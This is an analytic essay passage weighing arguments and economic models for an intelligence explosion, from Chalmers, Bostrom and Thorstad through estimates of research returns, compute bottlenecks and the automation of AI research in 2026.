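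A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage or a ban on research would count, as would a lack of motivation, for instance if people designed AI+ systems to have no interest in building successors. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. An AI+ system that is unable to build anything better would be a counterexample to the third premise, not a defeater.

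In support of the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. The second premise depends on people building AI by a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction isn't such a method, but programming is, since programmers soon improve on almost every program.

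The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself. Chalmers imagined a chain of systems, each of which builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio. If every system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, intelligence can level off. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the systems never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

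The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection in one of 26 commentaries on the paper. Chalmers (2012) answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions exclude shrinking steps, because each system in the chain has to surpass its maker by the fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that such steps will be possible. Chalmers recognized this and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had examined the proportionality thesis, which he thought the argument might largely depend on. He also admitted that he had no knockdown argument for superintelligence.

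Chalmers had already weakened the thesis in two useful ways. It only has to hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred steps. It also does not have to be about intelligence, which may not be a single measurable thing. Another ability, such as programming, could drive its own growth in the same way, provided that abilities people care about rise along with it. Chalmers regarded it as an open question how many would, since rapid growth in programming ability might do little for the ability to make peace.

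The argument also doesn't depend on progress accelerating, since steady exponential growth would be enough. If each generation took six months, 49 generations would take about 25 years, which is "soon" in Chalmers's sense.

### Bostrom's ratio

In "The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion", a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how quickly a system would pass from human level to far beyond it. His answer starts from a ratio:

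rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula only relates these quantities, and could equally describe the yield of a wheat field, so Bostrom's argument depends on his claims about the two terms.

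At first, all the optimization power comes from the people running the project and from the rest of the world. As the system improves, it contributes more to its own design. At the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else combined, and from then on each gain adds substantially to the optimization power behind the next one. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant and optimization power equals the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially.

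To get something faster, Bostrom supposed that recalcitrance falls. Let a constant outside effort, c, double the system's capability, I, every 18 months before the crossover, which he thought roughly in line with Moore's law plus improvements in software. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. Adding the system's own effort, which Bostrom set equal to I, gives

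dI/dt = (c + I) × I

Once I is much larger than c, this is close to dI/dt = I², the hyperbolic case in which r is 2. Counting from the crossover, the time it takes to reach x times the capability at that point is

t = 18 × log₂(2x / (x + 1)) months

Capability doubles after 7.5 months, is ten times as high after 15.5, and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom also wrote that it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, though the exact figure is 17.97, less than a day before the singularity. In this model the singularity always comes exactly one old doubling time after the crossover, so the 18-month result follows directly from the assumed doubling time of 18 months.

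Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, repeats these numbers correctly but makes Bostrom sound more confident than he was. Bostrom offered the curve "for illustration only" and expected it to fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. Thorstad also says Bostrom argues that a takeoff within minutes to years is highly likely. Bostrom wrote that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" and that nobody can rule out a slow one.

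### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim that the supposed growth in intelligence would follow.

He first argues that sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude has a low prior probability, so those who predict it bear the burden of proof and must offer strong evidence, not just show that nothing rules it out. Rapid growth often stops. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

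This demand is fair for anyone who offers Bostrom's curve as a forecast, but it has less force against Chalmers, who claimed less. In *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, Harris says Thorstad's paper targets a process that takes "years or months at the most". As an example of growth that may be too slow for an explosion, Thorstad mentions intelligence that doubles every two years and so takes twenty years to rise a thousandfold. That pace would satisfy Chalmers's third premise. A low probability also does not make the subject negligible. Chalmers remarked in his reply that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

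Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Someone fishing in a deep pond catches the careless fish near the surface first, then waits longer and longer for the rest. He says that having a machine do the fishing doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the pond. He is probably right, and many models of an intelligence explosion already include this effect. But he defines research productivity as what a fixed amount of research yields, and in a self-improvement loop the amount of research isn't fixed. In Ord's model, the outcome depends on how λ compares with β, so the existence of β alone doesn't settle it.

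The third reason is bottlenecks. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion, but his example shows only a limit on speed, since research could continue indefinitely at up to ten times its earlier rate.

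Bottlenecks weaken Chalmers's fallback position. In his reply, he suggested that if intelligence itself reached a limit, speed and numbers might do almost as well. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thought it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Such a being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as they did. But the project also had to enrich uranium and build reactors, which would take much longer than a second however fast the being thought.

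Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this point. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the most promising hypothesis to test instead of picking at random, and a test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. An agent with a score of 1 can then find productive hypotheses at most ten times as fast as an agent with a score of 0.1, however hard the problem. In simulations where each physical test took a hundred times as long as a digital one, even the agent with a score of 1 needed 902 units of time for physical research, compared with 9.4 for digital research. The tenfold limit follows from the model's definition of intelligence, though, which leaves out the ability to invent quicker tests or tests that settle several questions at once. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital work,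 where trial and error is fast. Much AI research is digital, although large training runs still take months.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that physical limits stop fast growth. Transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if designers pack in too many, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but thought it would be very surprising if evolution had brought the human brain close to them. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect growth to end, though Chalmers's point is a good reason to doubt that it would end just above human level.

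### Chess ratings and the measurement of intelligence

Thorstad's fifth and most interesting reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, a claim Thorstad doubts is meaningful.

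The computer scientist Ed Felten had used chess in the same way some years earlier. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line for more than thirty years while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. Readers replied, as Ord does to papers that call progress in chess linear, that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of winning have grown exponentially.

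Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He conceded that the two scales make identical predictions, but he thought Elo was the more natural measure of skill because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes, each 200 points wide. He also expected progress to flatten on either scale, since a program cannot do better than perfect play, which one estimate put at an Elo rating of about 3600.

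The choice of scale matters less than the conclusions each side draws from it. Thorstad writes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing capacity, it can grow exponentially only if capacity grows super-exponentially. This is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of capacity, but not if it follows the square root. If capacity doubles every two years, its square root doubles every four, which is slower but still exponential. Chess skill looks more like the square-root case when measured by odds. At Felten's figure of about 50 points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third each year, or about 5,600-fold in thirty years. Over the same period, computing power that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold. On this scale too, skill grows more slowly than computing power, but its growth is exponential rather than linear.

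On the exponential scale, a thousandfold advantage in odds is 1,200 Elo points, or six of the Chess Federation's classes. That gap is big, but it already exists between human players, so anyone who uses odds to show that progress is explosive cannot also treat "a thousand times more intelligent" as a synonym for godlike. Chalmers had already noted in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked readers to stay with measures that match their intuitions.

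The Elo reply covers only part of Thorstad's evidence, because it is less clear that an exponential scale would be meaningful for the weather or for oil reservoirs. Also, none of these tasks is AI research. A self-improvement loop depends on how much more research a system does when its capability rises, and neither the odds of winning at chess nor the Elo rating measures this.

### The evidence for proportionality

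A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied Good's argument. The parody defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, and Chalmers suggested that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Anyone defending Good's argument must therefore give a reason to think that designing AI is different in this respect.

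Chalmers's one piece of historical evidence was that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. The first is that it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made and no bottleneck had appeared. Returns can be high at that stage, but the proportionality thesis is about what happens dozens of steps later. The second is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad allows that the argument could be about design skill throughout, but the example would still fail, because Turing may have been far better at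 design than the average person and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

These objections succeed. Turing's example shows little more than that exceptional people sometimes make exceptional things. But the last objection applies only to the machines of Turing's day. Ord lists cases in which AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Researchers can now try to measure how a system's skill at AI research relates to the skill of the system it helps to build.

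Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offered better evidence than Chalmers did. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment: if a mind puts its work into bigger, faster or better-designed minds, how much extra mental work comes back? He explained what is at stake with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. (He added that he was not arguing from the analogy, since uranium bricks do not try to get round obstacles.)

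Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", useful results grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. A system that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908, reinvests them and gets 6.915, and after that gains almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", many minds reinvest at a gradually rising rate, much as in economic growth. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

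He based his argument against the fizzle on human evolution. If better minds required exponentially more effort, each step towards modern humans should have taken evolution far longer than the last. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that AI could do more than we would expect from human history. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge or speed up. An AI system might use its gains to enlarge and speed up its own mind.

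Yudkowsky called his own summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also a blind search, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of improving it. The record also stops at the human level, where Chalmers's third premise begins. Still, it covers several large steps instead of one, and it counts against the idea that intelligence becomes much harder to improve as it approaches the human level. Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is stronger because it doesn't depend on fossils. Past growth came from a feedback loop with an important link missing, so a forecaster can't simply extend the old curve, though this doesn't show that future growth will be explosive.

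### Whether Bostrom misread Moore's law

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level system were a simulated brain, programmers could quickly simplify it. A system might absorb a large library or the internet, or run on far more hardware. A single missing insight might be the only remaining obstacle, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough to take over improving it. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but thinks the gains would be too small to bring a system to superintelligence, and he says the last two just restate the hope of an explosion.

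In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why a human-level system that can read very fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers exploit easy improvements as soon as they can, so few should be left for a sudden leap. The development of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the public internet while the models were still well short of human ability.

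The only remaining historical support for recalcitrance that falls as 1/I is Moore's law. Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread it, because the doubling was in hardware rather than intelligence and did not happen with constant effort. According to a study he cites, the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which on Bostrom's model would make growth slower than exponential.

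Both corrections are right, but the one about effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than Thorstad suggests. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is the effort needed for a fixed gain, such as another million transistors on a chip. The eighteen-fold rise is in the effort needed to double the number of transistors, and a doubling in 2014 added vastly more of them than one in 1971. If the number doubled every two years, it grew about 3 million-fold over the period. Even with eighteen times the effort per doubling, the effort per added transistor therefore fell about 165,000-fold. Recalcitrance then falls roughly as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and the exponent in the late stage of Bostrom's model drops from 2 to about 1.8, which is still well above 1.

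So the case against Bostrom's curve rests on the other correction, that more hardware does not mean proportionately more intelligence. The same figures show how far short of proportion it could fall. Suppose the research done by AI systems grows as some power, q, of their hardware capacity. The exponent for hardware is then about 0.8 + q, which is above 1 whenever q is above 0.2. Even if research grew only with the square root of capacity, the loop would run away on paper. If it grew only with the logarithm, as in Yudkowsky's fizzle, the loop would slow down. (The calculation assumes that the trend of those decades continues and leaves out every delay and physical limit, so it tests the logic of the model and predicts nothing.)

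### Which premises survive

Chalmers's first two premises hold up well. Thorstad hardly disputes them, and little evidence supports the remaining objections, such as that the brain is not a machine or that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible.

The third premise is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has shown that it is probable. The universal form of the proportionality thesis, which says "always", has no serious support and must fail at some point because of diminishing returns. The restricted form, in which one kind of system improves over dozens of generations, is compatible with all of Thorstad's points about fishing, bottlenecks and atoms, and would be enough for superintelligence within decades. However, it lacks positive evidence from systems that already do AI research.

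Bostrom's premise that intelligence grows at the rate of optimization power divided by recalcitrance is safe because it assumes so little. The crossover, where an AI system drives most of its own improvement, is plausible if AI systems can do most kinds of research, and it matters even without a singularity. The premise that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, has no good historical basis as a claim about intelligence, so the 18-month curve is not a sound basis for predicting dates. However, an explosion would not need a fall that steep, since growth proportional to any power of I above 1 would be enough.

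Thorstad has therefore shown, as he intended, that the philosophical arguments don't justify confidence in an intelligence explosion. But his five reasons don't support his stronger claim that the falsity of the explosion hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The arguments better support Ord's view. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

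## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

Whether AI research has a growth exponent above 1 depends partly on how research in general works, which economists have studied for decades. Most writers on an intelligence explosion start from the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and Ord adapted. In this model, λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work, and β is higher when good ideas run out faster. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers work only about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 30 per cent each time technology doubles, so the growth rate stays steady only if the amount of research keeps growing.

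When AI systems do the research, the growth exponent, r, is 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes only if λ exceeds β. A small difference between λ and β can determine whether it does. In the table, the level of technology, A, starts at 1, and the general pace, k, is 1 a year.

| λ | β | r | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
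| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |

With r at 1.1, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, and with r at 0.9 it takes 7 per cent more. If both systems start out growing at 100 per cent a year, their rates after one year are 111 and 91 per cent. The faster system is then only about a tenth ahead, a gap too small to measure reliably. The difference is clear after five years, but by then the faster system is halfway to its singularity. The slower one still grows a thousandfold in ten years.

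Many papers on this subject use the letter r differently, for the ratio λ/β. This ratio, which can be called the returns ratio, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio and the exponent both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise their values differ. In the first row of the table, for example, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

### Measuring the returns to research

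Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the returns ratio with AI systems that write papers. One system starts by writing one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the number of systems in the equations becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the explosion happens when the number of papers needed for a doubling rises by less than a factor of two each time.

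Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β before AI does any of the research. If a technology grows steadily, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology, so the ratio is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's. A field whose technology improves by 20 per cent a year while its research effort grows by 10 per cent has a ratio of 2.

The best-known evidence on β comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity is falling in many fields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite it to show that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors takes more and more research. Thorstad, arguing against Bostrom, used the Bloom study's finding of an eighteen-fold rise in the effort needed to double chip density.

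Falling productivity shows that β is above zero, but it does not show that β is above λ. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so the returns ratio for chips was about 5. Eth and Davidson also report a ratio of about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect it is somewhat too high. Progress in chips did not become explosive because people designed the chips, and better chips did not produce more people.

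For software, the numbers are lower and less certain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many times efficiency doubled each time research effort doubled in several fields, using the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Even for computer vision, which has the best data, the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also concerns the computing needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing needed to run one.

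Eth and Davidson raised these estimates to between 1 and 4, because software research also makes AI systems more capable and because gains from different techniques multiply. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing fast, and it would not grow in a software-only explosion.

A sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, shows each adjustment. It starts with the 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it to 2.8 to account for gains in capability. Including better prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques raises the estimate to 4. A fixed supply of computing power for experiments lowers it to 3, and the loss of easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. Assuming that software research will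 have used up more of its easy gains by 2030 brings the final estimate to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Hardly any of these steps directly measures what it is meant to estimate. The doubling for capability, for example, comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and the forecast would be that the acceleration fizzles out. The figure of 1.2 is a reasonable guess, but it is weak evidence that the ratio is above 1.

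It also implies a rather gentle explosion. The central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, and labour and computing power each count for half of the research input. The growth exponent is therefore 1 + 0.3 − 0.25, or 1.05, and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. In the model, the returns ratio also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then begins to slow.

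Davidson and Houlden still estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would happen within a single year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years' worth would. On their central estimates, most of this progress comes from an initial eightfold speed-up when AI takes over the research, rather than from later acceleration, so someone who doubts that r is above 1 could accept much of the forecast.

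### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test a new idea. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, each will have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments and may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, expresses this objection in a standard economic formula, in which the parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is zero or more, extra labour can always make research faster. If ρ is negative, research has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. When labour and computing power have equal weight, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed.

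Epoch AI applied an estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, about −0.4, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. The limit rises to 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1,024 times if it is −0.1. Near the limit, further growth in AI labour has almost no effect, but ideas keep getting harder to find. The growth exponent then falls back to 1 − β, which is below 1, and growth slows. Such a bottleneck therefore ends an explosion, though research may by then be running at many times its old speed.

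The only direct estimates for AI companies disagree about whether limited computing power would put a ceiling on research progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they could estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the companies shifted from labour to computing power in response. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, while one above 1 means that labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid it. One estimate was 2.58.

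But larger models may need larger experiments, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have started one without AI's help.

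Both estimates rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

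In reply to the manufacturing comparison, Davidson argues that economists estimated ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The workers in those studies also did not become cleverer or think faster. He adds that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

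A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over the past decade, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also rising and may have made up for the lost experiments.

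Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because talks with AI researchers convinced him that a maximum speed of AI progress below 30 times the present one is implausible. In that range, limited computing power would hardly slow an explosion at first but might well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply the effective computing power behind AI training by at least 100,000 within a year.

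### How many researchers can work at once

AI labour can grow in numbers or in speed, and an increase in speed accelerates research more than an equal increase in numbers. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher in a company with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each of which thinks 30 times as fast. In their simplest calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Adding researchers helps less because they often duplicate one another's work.

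Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual model still overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, so a big enough team could reach any speed. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

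He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results together. Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is an example. In his model, the useful research effort at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the ability to use it in parallel. Until now labour has usually been scarcer. If AI makes it abundant, one of three things could happen:

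- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of labour. The usual result then stands, and growth explodes if λ exceeds β.
- It improves more slowly than the supply of labour but faster than technology as a whole. Growth still explodes, but later.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

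Measurements of the returns ratio come from a period when labour was the scarcer input, so they cannot distinguish between these cases. A ratio above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion driven by software alone, though a ratio below 1 would still rule one out.

Two features of AI research probably limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed it up. First, many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. This is one source of the minimum generation time that keeps Ord's loops from reaching infinity. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems may do this far better than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of every experiment. Trammell expects a large jump in the number that can usefully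 work together, but that number would still be finite. Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, and he has no estimate of how tight the limit is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time, to find the point where extra agents stop helping. The experiment would be cheap compared with most AI research.

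### The tasks that AI cannot do

The models so far treat AI research as one kind of work, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

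Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much research it produces on them with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and do less of each. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

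Growth can explode even if AI never takes over every research task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. In Tadepalli's calibration, research can run at most about six times as fast as people could manage alone if they still do half the tasks, and about 35 times as fast if they do a quarter. Each further halving of the human share raises the limit nearly sixfold.

To find out how fast it shrinks, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, with data on how long research tasks take people. The returns ratio was 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The fifth of simulations with the slowest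 improvement produced no explosions, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so a bottleneck there would lower the 49 per cent figure.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, with people still doing much of the work. They calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise in Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a figure of about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents. That figure is below the threshold but has been rising, though self-reports are weak evidence for either conclusion.

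They also suggest that AI might quickly get better at making AI research more efficient without getting much better at other valuable work. An explosion in this narrow skill could have little effect outside the laboratories. Chalmers had raised the same doubt about whether programming ability would bring other abilities with it, and the economic models don't resolve it.

### Software, chips and factories

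AI could improve chips as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better algorithms and produce better training data. In the chip-technology loop, they make each chip more powerful by doing the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, robots make more chips by building and running the factories and the mines that supply them.

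Automation will probably reach the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. The delays get longer in the same order. Training a new model takes about three months, new chip technology takes many months to reach a large stock of chips, and a new factory takes years. There are three types of intelligence explosion because one might need only the software loop, both software and chip technology, or all three loops.

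The software loop is the quickest but the least likely to accelerate. The three researchers give it about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating by itself. Adding chip technology, with its much better historical returns, raises the chance to about 75 per cent, and adding chip production raises it to about 90 per cent. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The figure for all three loops is high because factories do not depend on new ideas in the way research does. If robots can build more robots, doubling their number doubles output, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. Machines that could do all the work of production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if nobody automated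 research. The effect of automating research alone is less clear, and depends largely on how well researchers can work in parallel. A scarce resource such as land would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. If land's share of income is 5 per cent, growth becomes exponential rather than faster, at about twenty times the rate at which technology improves.

The feedback loops also strengthen each other, so several that are too weak to produce explosive growth alone may do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops is greater than the diminishing returns. Growth in the whole economy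 could therefore become explosive even if an estimate for software alone falls short of the threshold.

A simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was automated. As with Bostrom's 18 months, the date follows from the assumptions, including the full automation of software research. The 5 per cent figure is more informative because it suggests that little automation outside software could be enough. The result also held with bottlenecks, provided that AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough.

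## How far AI research is automated in 2026

Whether a self-improvement loop is already running is partly a matter of measurement, and in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published many relevant figures. Some suggest that AI has multiplied output eight or twelve times, others that it has not quite doubled it. Much of the disagreement disappears once four quantities are kept apart:

- the share of code that AI writes
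- the speed-up of individual tasks, such as writing a program or setting up an experiment
- the speed-up of research as a whole, meaning how much faster a company finds better algorithms and training methods
- the rate of capability progress, meaning how fast the models themselves improve

A large gain in coding speed can shrink at each step on the way to better models. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 65, so she does about 1.5 times as much. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the company has no extra chips to run them on, research as a whole speeds up by only the square root of that, about 1.24 times. If half of all past progress came from larger training runs, which faster coding doesn't affect, the models improve only 12 per cent faster.

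The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. An engineer who used to spend a morning writing a program may now spend it checking the AI's version, in which case the AI's share has risen from zero to 100% without saving her any time.

### Code and tasks

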